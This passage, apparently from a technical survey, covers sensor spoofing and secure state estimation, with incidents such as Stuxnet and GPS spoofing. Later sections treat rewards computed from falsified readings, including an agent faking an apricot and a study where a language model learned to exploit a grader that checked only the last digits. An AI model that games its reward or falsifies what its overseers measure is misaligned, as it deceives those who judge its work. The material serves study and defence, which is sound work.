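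The false amounts in these tests were constant, so it is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to the probing. Andersson and Dán also assume that the attacker can't change the commands or the program.

### Sensors the attacker can't falsify

A sealed sensor with a secure connection changes the recovery condition itself. Recall that recovery fails when two different states can explain the same readings, each with at most s spoofed sensors. If the operator knows that some sensors are honest, no explanation may treat them as spoofed. The two states must then give the same readings at every protected sensor, and at most 2s unprotected sensors can respond to the difference between them. So an estimator can recover the state exactly when, for every nonzero difference z, either

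- at least one protected sensor responds to z, or
- more than 2s unprotected sensors respond to z.

In other words, the system must remain observable after losing any 2s of its unprotected sensors.

The five-sensor cart normally tolerates one spoofed sensor. A position sensor's readings alone determine both position and speed, so if engineers protect one position sensor, the estimator can recover the state even if the other four sensors are all spoofed. Protecting one or both speedometers instead leaves the tolerance at one, because a shift in position still affects only the three unprotected position sensors.

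Protecting a sensor doesn't reduce its noise, so if the other four sensors give false readings, the estimate is only as accurate as the protected sensor. If the attacker also controls the motor, the engineers must protect a speedometer as well, because a position sensor can't detect the rocking motion described earlier.

### Authenticating some of the readings

When the attacker can reach only the network, cryptography can protect the readings. The sensor attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the reading and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any reading whose tag doesn't match. But tags take up space, and basic messages on a standard car network carry only 64 bits of data, so there may not be time to send a tag with every reading.

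Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that occasional tags are enough to stop the estimation error from growing without limit. They let the attacker falsify every sensor at all other times and know the authentication schedule in advance. The sensors must authenticate all their readings for f consecutive steps, with a limited time between these blocks. It is enough for f to be the smaller of two numbers:

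- the number of consecutive readings from all sensors that determine the state;
- the number of eigenvalues of A with magnitude 1 or more.

The five-sensor cart needs only one authenticated step at a time, because its position and speed readings together give the state directly. A cart with only position sensors needs two authenticated steps in a row.

An authenticated reading limits the attacker even before it arrives, because a large estimation error at its arrival would produce a large residual. In the earlier example of a plant that multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step, a stealthy attacker could raise the error to 175 after 50 readings. If every tenth reading is authentic, the attacker must bring the error back to 0.3 for each authentic reading, and the error can never exceed about 0.76. Jovanov and Pajic report satisfactory control in three car case studies with fewer than 10% of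 messages authenticated. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) builds on intermittent authentication with schedules that still deliver commands on time and use spare network capacity to authenticate extra readings.

Engineers can also use Mo and Sinopoli's condition for unlimited stealthy error to choose which sensors to protect permanently. They can rule out such errors by protecting, for each unstable eigenvector, at least one sensor that responds to it. On the cart, this again means protecting a position sensor.

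### What the defences presuppose

Watermarks, moving targets, codes and authentication tags all depend on a secret. They stop protecting the system once an attacker learns it, and the operator may not notice. A sealed sensor needs no secret at the instrument, but someone has to guard the sensor and its surroundings.

The defences also need an honest party to issue the commands and run the tests. A dishonest controller would know its own watermark and could pass it to the false sensors, which could then simulate the right response. If the controller held the secret keys, it could also produce valid codes and tags. A protected sensor would still report correctly, but its readings would help only if they reached a monitor the controller couldn't alter.

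## What has happened when real vehicles and plants were spoofed?

Attackers and researchers have both falsified sensor readings on working machines, and in most of the well-known cases one cause falsified several readings at once. The recovery theory assumes a limit on how many sensors an attacker controls, but it doesn't model why sensors might fail together.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet ran inside the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, so it could falsify any reading that passed through them. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from a group of centrifuges and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The plant's protection program kept running but received only the recorded values. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal operation.

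In June 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus found the malware while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. No alarm in the plant had exposed the attack. International inspectors had reportedly noticed months earlier that the plant was replacing unusually many centrifuges, but they didn't know why. For the infected controllers, the number of attacked sensors s could equal the total number p, and the only remaining evidence was outside the readings.

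### A drone and a yacht

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position, its speed and the time from weak radio signals. Spoofing replaces those signals with counterfeits, whereas jamming drowns them out. In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas at Austin, led by Todd Humphreys, spoofed a small helicopter drone during a test in New Mexico. The false signals made the hovering drone appear to climb, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. The team deceived only the drone's receiver, but the autopilot relied on that receiver for several of its inputs.

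A year later the same group misdirected a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, in the Mediterranean, using spoofing equipment on board. The false signals reached both of the yacht's satellite antennas. When the navigation display showed the yacht slipping off course, the crew steered to correct it, and each correction took the yacht further from its true route. No alarm sounded. The display showed a straight track, but the yacht's wake was visibly curved.

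The second antenna would have helped if the first had broken, but it could not protect against a false signal that reached both. Humphreys and a colleague, Jahshan Bhatti, later showed that a slow false drift can be mistaken for the effect of an ocean current. This attack is stealthy in the sense used earlier, because it looks like a disturbance that the monitor has to tolerate.

### Aircraft and ships

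Spoofing has since become a regular hazard near war zones. Airlines' reports of GPS spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming rose 67%, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) identifies armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. Busy civilian airports are also affected. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* reports almost 2,000 jamming and spoofing incidents at Indian airports since 2023.

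The number of spoofed flights is uncertain because crews don't report every case. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 10,497 spoofing reports between January 2023 and September 2024 from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency. It also cites a working group's estimate that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month in the summer of 2024. The figures come from different data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most cases go unreported.

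Automatic recordings from aircraft are more consistent. They show 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. But jamming and solar storms can also cause losses, so the figures don't isolate spoofing. In February 2026, IATA was still developing a way to identify spoofing in these recordings. Seven months later, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had no defined real-time system for detecting all threats of this kind.

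Pilots usually notice jamming at once, because equipment stops receiving a signal. A spoofed receiver keeps working and gives a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit. The effects can then spread through the aircraft, because many systems use the same satellite position or time:

| System | Possible effect of interference |
|---|---|
| Navigation computer | Degraded or false position |
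| Ground speed | Abnormal difference from airspeed |
| Terrain warning | False "pull up" calls, or no call at all |
| Terrain display | Map shifted from the true position |
| Position broadcast to other aircraft and controllers | False position, or none |
| Collision avoidance | Loss of the system |
| Text and satellite links with controllers | Loss of the links |
| Runway-overrun protection | Loss of the system |

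The terrain warning is meant to alert a crew that has lost track of its position, but a false satellite position can mislead the crew and make the warning unreliable at the same time. The mismatch between ground speed and airspeed is more useful, because airspeed comes from air-pressure instruments that the false signal doesn't affect. The cart's speedometer can likewise expose a false position that moves at the wrong speed. IATA also advises crews to compare their position with ground radio beacons, inertial instruments and air traffic control. The disruption can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, a significant number of the receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover.

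One transmitter can also mislead many ships. In June 2017 about 20 ships in the Black Sea received satellite positions miles from their true ones, and Humphreys thought spoofing was the most likely cause. Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping-data company, concluded that spoofing had probably drawn the tanker *Stena Impero* into Iranian waters before Iran seized it in 2019. In 2026 the company found the strongest and most frequent signs of spoofing in the Black Sea, the Sea of Azov, the Red Sea near Sudan, and Russia's Baltic and Arctic ports. It also found that spoofing had become harder to detect over the previous year.

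The evidence that ships have been spoofed comes largely from the positions they broadcast, but some crews falsify those broadcasts while knowing their true position. An observer on shore who has only the broadcast may be unable to tell whether the ship's receiver was spoofed or its crew faked the position.

Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have attached a cryptographic signature to their navigation messages, so receivers that can check it can reject forged messages. The signature doesn't help against jamming, and it isn't enough on its own to detect genuine signals that someone has recorded and rebroadcast.

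### A brake sensor

An attacker can also falsify a sensor's readings by changing its physical surroundings. In 2013 Shoukry, Martin and colleagues spoofed a magnetic wheel-speed sensor from a production car this way, without altering the sensor or its wiring (*Noninvasive Spoofing Attacks For Anti-lock Braking Systems*). Encrypting the sensor's readings wouldn't have stopped the attack.

The researchers worked on a laboratory bench, where a motor turned the toothed ring that the sensor reads. A second sensor, which they did not attack, recorded the true speed. A crude attack made the reading wrong but couldn't control it, while a more careful one made the sensor report almost exactly the speed the researchers had chosen.

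The evidence for how the attack affects a whole car comes from a simulation. A driver brakes on a patch of ice, and the attack falsifies only one reading, making the right rear wheel's sensor report a speed of zero. The anti-lock system treats a wheel that has stopped while the car is moving as locked, so it applies no brake to that wheel. The other three wheels slow down, the right rear wheel keeps turning, and the car slides off the road.

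Each of a car's four wheel-speed sensors measures a different wheel, and the system exists because those wheels can turn at different speeds on a slippery road. If one sensor is spoofed, the other three give only weak evidence about that wheel's speed. The number of sensors therefore overstates the protection, as it did for the cart with many speedometers.

### One cause, many false readings

The brake attack falsified one sensor. In Stuxnet and the drone, yacht and aircraft incidents, a single cause falsified several readings or affected several systems that used them. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, but they show that assuming an attacker must capture sensors one by one can be badly misleading.

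The theory can handle this with a small change. An engineer lists the groups of sensors that one cause could falsify together, such as every receiver that uses satellite signals or every sensor on the same network cable, instead of counting individual sensors. If only one such cause is at work, two competing explanations of the readings can involve two different falsified groups. By the same argument as before, the estimator can therefore recover the state if and only if the plant stays observable after losing any two groups. Detecting that something is wrong only requires the plant to stay observable after losing any one group.

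The cart with three position sensors and two speedometers tolerates one spoofed sensor. But if all three position sensors are satellite receivers, one transmitter can shift them by the same three metres without being detected. Replacing one receiver with a laser that measures the distance to the end of the track lets the estimator detect the disagreement. It still can't identify whether the laser or the satellite signal is false, because the only other sensors are the speedometers, which don't measure position. Replacing a second receiver with another kind of position sensor, such as a camera that reads marks on the track, would let the estimator correct the error. Each design has three position sensors, but the number of independent causes of error rises from one to three.

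This analysis depends on an accurate list of groups. Whoever writes the list has to know, for example, that the terrain warning and the navigation computer use the same receiver, or that two sensors from different makers run the same faulty software.

### A resilient estimator on a ground vehicle

The best-documented hardware test of the recovery theory comes from a University of Pennsylvania group. *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyberphysical Systems* (Pajic, Weimer and colleagues, 2017) describes an estimator installed on the LandShark, an electric ground robot whose cruise control has to hold a chosen speed. The estimator used three sensors: a wheel encoder on each side and a satellite receiver.

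Like the exact decoder described earlier, their estimator searches for the state that explains the readings with the fewest spoofed sensors, but it allows readings from unspoofed sensors to differ from the model by a set tolerance. This tolerance covers noise, errors in the model and small differences in when the sensors take readings. With only three sensors, the search is short enough to repeat while the robot drives.

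The researchers set the robot's target speed to one metre per second and attacked each sensor in turn during a run of about 110 seconds. Most of the attacks made one sensor indicate four metres per second. The robot reached the target speed and held it. When the researchers replaced the resilient estimator with an ordinary observer for about five seconds, the robot could not hold its speed under attack.

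The proved guarantee is much looser than this result. It allows an error of up to 0.72 metres per second, so a robot with an estimated speed of one metre per second could be moving at anything from 0.28 to 1.72. Most of that margin comes from the satellite receiver, whose readings could be up to 125 milliseconds off schedule, compared with about a tenth of a millisecond for the encoders. A receiver with less timing error would tighten the guarantee without any change to the algorithm.

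The estimator keeps the speed estimate within this bound, but it isn't guaranteed to detect an attack or identify the false sensor, and Pajic and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also assume that the attacker controls only one of the three sensors at any time. They ran each sensor's software separately to make this assumption more likely to hold, but acknowledge that an attacker who reached the robot's internal network might falsify more than one sensor. In the slides *Design and Implementation of Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pajic, Bezzo and colleagues also list a version installed in an American-built car, but give no performance figures for it.

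### Detectors at a water-treatment plant

Detectors are easier to add to an existing plant than resilient estimators, because they don't change the controller. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared several detectors on a room-sized water-treatment plant built for research. It tested both checking each residual separately and using the cumulative-sum test described earlier.

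The first attacks were simple. In one, the researchers made a sensor report that the water's pH was too high, so the controller kept the acid pump running and the water became dangerously acidic. Both tests raised an alarm. In a second attack, the pump kept running after it was commanded to switch off but reported that it had stopped, and only the cumulative test detected this. That test also caught several random attacks, so its detection rate on this evidence was 100%.

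Urbina and colleagues argue that the detection rate means little, because it is zero by definition against a stealthy attacker. Such an attacker keeps false readings just below the alarm threshold, and makes them smaller if the operator lowers it. The researchers therefore measure how much damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time, and compare it with the average time between false alarms.

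By this measure, the pH controller was hard to protect. The researchers compared three models of how the water responds to acid. With the most detailed model, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, the level at which acid damages the plant's filters and pipes. With the other two, it took less than three minutes. Even the loosest thresholds in this comparison gave a false alarm about every two minutes, too often for any operator to keep investigating them.

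A water tank gave better results, partly because of the simple law that its change in volume is the inflow minus the outflow. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 metres. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. When the monitor checked each residual separately, the tank could overflow unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. With the cumulative test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented overflows.

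The cumulative test does better because it lets the attacker add less error over time. If the monitor checks each residual separately, the attacker can add an error just under the threshold at every step. With the cumulative test, the attacker can add errors that large only until the running total nears the alarm level. After that, each new error must be no larger than the small allowance for ordinary noise.

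One alarm every 170 minutes is still more than eight a day from a single tank. The estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation, long enough for about three such alarms, so the true rate could be quite different.

To see how the tests perform at full scale, the researchers recorded traffic from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack it, so they calculated which false readings would have passed. The cumulative test again allowed less deviation for the same rate of false alarms. Modelling two closely related signals together reduced the deviation further, but this assumed that the attacker controlled only one of them. If both signals passed through the same compromised controller, modelling them together might give no protection.

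### Attackers who adapt

No trial on real equipment can include every attack worth testing. A stealthy attack on the water plant's pumps would have broken them by switching them on and off rapidly, so Urbina and colleagues studied attacks on actuators in a simulated power grid instead. Simulations allow any attack, but their false-alarm rates are less reliable because they leave out irregularities found in real plants. Recordings from a working plant give more reliable false-alarm rates but limit which attacks can be tested.

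In the simulated grid, the choice of controller also mattered. An attacker who controlled the actuators could hold the grid's frequency away from its target if the controller responded only to the current error. A controller that also responded to the error accumulated over time eventually brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could be large. Responding to accumulated error didn't help against false sensor readings, because the controller was then correcting the wrong frequency.

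Random attacks are a poor test of what an intelligent attacker could do. Pajic and colleagues simulated 200 random systems, each with 1,000 combinations of attack and noise, and compared the largest error with the proved limit. The error reached at most about 20% of the limit in systems with ten state values and five sensors, and only 2% in systems with 20 state values and 11 sensors. These low figures don't show that the limit is too pessimistic, because for systems with one to three state values the researchers constructed attacks that reached it exactly. They suggest that random attacks become less likely to produce the worst case as a system grows.

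The robot trial has the same weakness, because its attacker mostly reported one fixed false speed. The only evidence that the estimator would withstand a cleverer attacker is the proof, which covers any false values on one sensor.

Changing the detector can catch an attacker who has adapted to the old one. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online library of research on cyber-physical systems, describes a method that learns the characteristic noise of each sensor and of the process it measures. In trials on a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution testbed, the method identified many sensors with more than 90% accuracy. It also detected attacks designed to evade ordinary statistical tests, but those attacks weren't designed to evade the new method. An attacker who knew about it could try to imitate the noise, or replay a recording of the sensor's own readings, which would already contain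 the noise.

Someone or something also has to respond to a detector's alarms. One option is to ignore the sensors after an alarm and run the plant from the model's predictions, but the operator has to be sure that a false alarm can't drive the plant into an unsafe state. Urbina and colleagues call the response to alarms one of the biggest problems left for future work.

Their measurements of damage also assume that the attacker controls only part of the system. No threshold limits the damage from an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator, because that attacker can simulate normal readings.

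## What can a reward or specification computed from sensor readings guarantee?

Spoofed readings can satisfy a specification or earn a reward when the plant's real behaviour would not. A score computed from readings is therefore trustworthy only if something rules out situations in which the same readings would be misleading.

### Two situations with the same readings

Let τ be an observation trace and F any rule that turns a trace into a score. F could be a reward total or a neural network's verdict. It could also be a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, which scores 1 if the trace satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Noise makes traces vary, so each situation has its own probability distribution over traces. Let P be the distribution when the plant really reaches its goal, and P′ the distribution when it doesn't and someone has spoofed the sensors.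 The expected scores are

Σ P(τ)F(τ) and Σ P′(τ)F(τ)

If P and P′ are the same distribution, the two sums have the same terms, so the expected scores are equal. This is true regardless of how F works or how much computing power it uses.

If two situations produce almost the same distribution of sensor traces, any score computed from those traces will have almost the same average in both. Specifically, if the probability of every set of traces differs by at most 0.01 between the two situations, the average of any score between 0 and 1 also differs by at most 0.01.

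Take the specification "the tank level eventually stays between 0.5 and 0.8 metres". Temporal logic writes it as

◇□(0.5 ≤ h ≤ 0.8)

where h is the level, ◇ means "at some time" and □ means "at every time from then on". In one situation, a pump fills the tank to 0.6 metres and holds it there. In the other, the tank is empty and an attacker makes the gauge report a simulated full tank, with the usual noise. Both situations satisfy the formula with the same probability, because the program that checks it has only the gauge's version of h.

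Rewriting the formula doesn't help, because the checker can't determine from the trace whether a clause like "and nobody has spoofed the gauge" is true. A flow meter on the inlet might help, because it adds new readings. If the gauge reports a rising level while no water flows in, the trace will differ from that of a tank being filled, unless the attacker falsifies the meter too.

(This formula also has a weakness unrelated to spoofing. No finite recording can confirm or refute it, since the level might still leave the range or settle into it later. Engineers can check a bounded version instead, for instance that the level enters the range within ten minutes and stays there for an hour.)

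For a learning agent, the two situations can be two courses of action, filling the tank or falsifying the gauge. If falsifying the gauge is quicker, the agent earns more reward by doing that. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an essay on AI alignment, describes an agent meant to put an apricot on a plate. An observer presses a reward button when they see an apricot there, so a cheap fake earns as much reward as a real one.

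In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a version of this for language models trained on answers that a program grades. Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The training record, including every prompt, answer, grade and model update, then has the same distribution whether or not any of the accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart.

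They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used audits that revealed whether accepted answers were correct, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

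The proof rules out a general guarantee, but some wrong answers are still detectable. Someone who knows the digit rules, for example, can spot an answer that breaks them. That knowledge works like an extra sensor because it comes from outside the grader's record.

### Scoring the recovered state

Secure state estimation offers a way out. If an attacker spoofs at most s sensors and the plant is 2s-sparse observable, the readings determine the true state. A program can therefore compute a score in three steps:

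1. Recover the starting state from the readings.
2. Use the plant model and the known inputs to calculate every later state.
3. Evaluate the reward or formula on those states instead of on the readings.

With exact sensors and a correct model, the computed score equals the score that someone with a perfect view of the plant would give. Fawzi and colleagues state their theorem for estimation and control, so applying it to scoring is an inference rather than their result.

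The new score is still computed from the trace, so identical traces still get the same score. This does no harm here, because two different plant trajectories can no longer produce the same trace as long as the attacker is limited to s sensors.

Suppose the tank has three gauges and at most one is spoofed. The level is 0.2 metres, but the attacker makes the first gauge report 0.6, so a specification computed from that gauge passes. The three readings are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Only a level of 0.2 is consistent with a single spoofed gauge, so a specification computed from the recovered state correctly fails. This score is reliable only if the assumed limit on spoofed gauges holds. If the attacker spoofs two, the readings are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the recovered level is 0.6, and the specification passes even though the tank is nearly empty.

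When several states remain plausible, the program can report a pass if every plausible state satisfies the specification, a failure if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. The earlier cart with two spoofed position sensors might have started at 4.0 or 7.0 metres. It certainly started short of the eight-metre mark, but whether it started beyond the five-metre mark is unknown. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) also adds a third truth value to temporal logic, because ordinary monitoring can confuse what the monitor can't observe with what is false.

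Sensor noise means that a specification has to be checked with a margin. If the estimated level is never wrong by more than 0.05 metres, an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75 guarantees that the true level is between 0.5 and 0.8. An estimate below 0.45 or above 0.85 guarantees that the true level is outside that range. With any other estimate, the true level could be inside or outside it. If the specification contains "always" or "never", the error bound must hold at every step, so Mishra and colleagues' bound on the average error isn't enough.

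*Abstraction-Free Control Synthesis to Satisfy Temporal Logic Constraints under Sensor Faults* (2022) describes a similar approach, but for controlling the plant rather than scoring it. The method keeps a separate state estimate for each possible fault pattern and searches for one command that satisfies the constraints under every pattern that remains possible.

A related idea in research on AI rewards is to define an agent's objective on its belief about the state instead of on its observations. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) credits Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna with analysing such objectives. For a tank, an estimator can use the plant model's equations to get from readings to the state. A program that reads ordinary language has no such equations, so it must first work out the relevant facts from raw text. The paper leaves open whether large models form a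 suitable description of those facts internally.

### Rewards that can be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn when it has no plant model and its rewards may be false. The paper starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states. It chooses an action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and receives a reward.

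A corrupt reward MDP adds a corruption function C for each state s, which turns the true reward R(s) into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

The true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1. In an honest state, C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the observed reward there is always 1. The performance measure is regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it could have if it had known the environment from the start.

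Their no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where any reward function and any corruption are possible. Every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest regret that any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each environment with an opposite one:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s) and C⁻_s(r) = C_s(1 − r)

The observed reward in the opposite environment is C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = R̂(s), the same as in the original. The agent therefore observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. If its true reward over t steps totals G in the original environment, it totals t − G in the opposite one.

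Now let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any behaviour could earn in the original environment. The highest total in the opposite environment is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are

- M − G in the original environment;
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the opposite one.

These add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

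The robot can't determine whether the high reward in the shower is false and the reward for baking cakes genuine, or the other way round, even if it spends more time in the shower or the kitchen.

Nik Khah (2026) turned this pairing into a test for language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. In a game with two buttons, a scorekeeper reports what each press earned. After four rounds the reports may flip, either because the payouts have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result. The reported history is identical in both cases, so the test adds a verified record of one round's real result, which is enough to tell them apart.

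Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, identified a dishonest scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one dishonest in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. It answered those cases perfectly when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question but often drew the wrong conclusion from the record. The model had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that reason first. Still, a particular program may fail to use the evidence correctly even when that evidence is guaranteed to be sufficient.

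### Why a limit on corruption isn't enough

To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They don't limit the size of the errors, because the false reward in cases like the shower can be as wrong as possible. The standard model of sensor attacks doesn't limit error size either.

This limit doesn't help ordinary reinforcement learning. With n risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, the regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, even in an easy environment where the agent can reach every state, stay in any of them and find high rewards in many. The result applies both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise true reward.

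Suppose there are four risky states, and the agent has visited them all.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if no state is corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

An agent that settles in D might be earning 0.25 per step when it could earn 1.00 in A. It then loses 0.75 per step, which is 1 − 1/4. An agent that distrusts D might settle in C instead, but the same observed rewards are possible if C is really worth 0.25 and A is worth 1.00. And if it settles in A, there may be no corruption at all, in which case D was the right choice. For nearly any starting beliefs, the agent ends up with a favourite state, and some environment that fits the evidence makes that favourite the worst choice. (Quantilisation, which means choosing at random among high-reward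 states, avoids the worst of this.)

The agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot learns the value of showering only in the shower, where its sensor is broken. Each state's reward therefore has only one sensor, and a false reading can't be checked against another.

### Feedback from somewhere else

Decoupled feedback removes this restriction by letting an agent in state s receive a report about the reward of another state s′. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen how much reward showering gives. Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption depends on the state in which the agent receives a report, not on the state the report describes. Reports received in a corrupt state can therefore be false whichever state they describe, while reports received in other states are correct.

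Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In either state, the agent receives reports that state 1 has reward 0 and state 2 has reward 1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would receive only the report about its current state. The table lists which states would have to be corrupt for each pair of true rewards.

| True rewards of states 1 and 2 | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states, ordinary feedback |
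|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | None | None |
| 0 and 0 | Both | State 2 |
| 1 and 1 | Both | State 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Both | Both |

Since at most one state is corrupt, decoupled feedback leaves only the correct answer. Ordinary feedback leaves three possibilities.

In general, the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state s′, reports about s′ are available from

- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

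A report from a safe state is always correct. Among more than 2q reports, at most q are false, so the majority is right.

The two-state example doesn't meet this condition, because only two states report on each reward and the condition requires more than 2q, which is two here. The agent succeeds only because the reports happen to agree. If state 2 had reported 1 and 0 instead, the agent would know that one state was corrupt but not which. More than q reporting states are enough to reveal a false report, and more than 2q are enough to correct it. The same two thresholds apply to sensors, with s in place of q.

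The theorem guarantees that the agent learns the rewards in a finite expected time, but that time could be very long. The proof considers an agent that moves at random and gives a bound of 4D·a^(2D)·N³ steps, where N is the number of states, a is the number of actions, and D is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that planned its route could need far fewer. Under the same conditions, Everitt and colleagues prove that the regret per step of an agent seeking true reward eventually falls to zero.

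They use the condition to compare ways of teaching an agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Occasional careful evaluations by a person can meet it if the agent receives them in a safe place, such as the laboratory. Stories that convey human values can meet it too, because they can describe any state and an agent could read them in many states. Learning from a person's actions is less secure because those actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. An agent that always misreads the person's action in one state as a wish to stay there might never receive evidence that it is wrong.

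The assumption about corruption suits broken sensors better than mistaken judges. A person who overrates a clean-looking kitchen will overrate it wherever the robot asks, so every report contains the same error and the majority is wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

### How the two theories correspond

| | Secure state estimation | Corrupt reward MDP with decoupled feedback |
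|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The plant's state | The true reward of every state |
| Source of readings | A sensor | A state in which the agent receives reports |
| Falsification | The attack vector e(t) | False reports from corrupt states |
| Limit on falsification | At most s sensors | At most q risky states |
| Trusted source | A protected sensor | A safe state |
| Condition for recovery | 2s-sparse observability | Reports on each reward from a safe state or more than 2q states |
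| Method | Find the state that requires the fewest spoofed sensors | Take a majority vote |
| Link between different quantities | The plant model, A and C | None |

The two theories become the same when we treat the list of true rewards as the state of a plant that never changes, and each reporting state as a sensor that measures some entries in the list. The recovery condition then requires that any difference between two lists change the readings of more than 2q sensors. Differences in a single reward affect the fewest sensors, so each reward needs more than 2q reporting states. Fawzi and colleagues point out that, without dynamics, their condition is the standard one for an error-correcting code.

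This view also shows that 2q is the true limit. Everitt and colleagues mention that slightly weaker conditions can be enough if the agent identifies and ignores corrupt states. That works when corrupt states are easy to detect, for example because they misreport every reward. But a corrupt state could misreport only one reward. If only 2q states report on that reward and none is safe, half of them can report one value and half another, and the agent cannot tell which half is corrupt.

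The biggest difference between the theories is that secure state estimation uses a plant model. Two readings from a position sensor are enough to calculate the cart's speed, because the model relates speed to position. In a corrupt reward MDP, the reward of one state implies nothing about the reward of another, so the agent needs several reports on each state.

An agent can sometimes correct a false reward if the designer knows how the true rewards in different states are related. Suppose the true reward along a track is known to follow a straight line, but its height and slope are unknown. The agent observes 0.2 at two metres, 1.0 at four metres, 0.6 at six and 0.8 at eight. One line passes through three of these points, and no other line passes through more than two. If at most one state is corrupt, it must be the one at four metres, where the true reward is 0.4. The agent can make this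 correction using only ordinary feedback because two different lines can agree at no more than one of the four positions. The conclusion depends on the true reward following a straight line, just as secure state estimation depends on an accurate plant model.

A second difference is that a corrupt reward MDP assumes the agent always knows its state. A robot with a spoofed position sensor could receive a correct reward and credit it to the wrong place. To rely on such a reward, the designer would need to protect both the state estimate and the reward.

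The limit s is also easier to justify than q, because an engineer can list a plant's sensors and consider what it would take to capture each. An agent may have too many possible states to list, and one fault can corrupt many of them. If water short-circuits the robot's reward sensor, every state in which the robot is wet is corrupt.

### Missing, random and disputed rewards

Several later models consider other faults in the reward. In a monitored MDP, the reward is sometimes hidden from the agent. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) guarantees that the agent learns the reward, provided that every reward it receives is truthful and each one has some chance of appearing. Missing rewards are easier to handle than false ones, because the agent knows which are missing and needs only one truthful report to learn a reward. If no reward ever appears, any behaviour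 could be the best, and the problem is called hopeless. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines the best worst-case behaviour for problems in which some rewards can never be observed.

Other papers assume that an adversary corrupts a random share of the samples rather than a fixed set of states. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) handles false rewards when that share is below one half. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify the agent's observation of its next state. Random corruption is much easier to overcome because most samples from each state are uncorrupted and the agent can return for more. Returning doesn't help if a state's reading is always false, as with the shower sensor that always reads 1.

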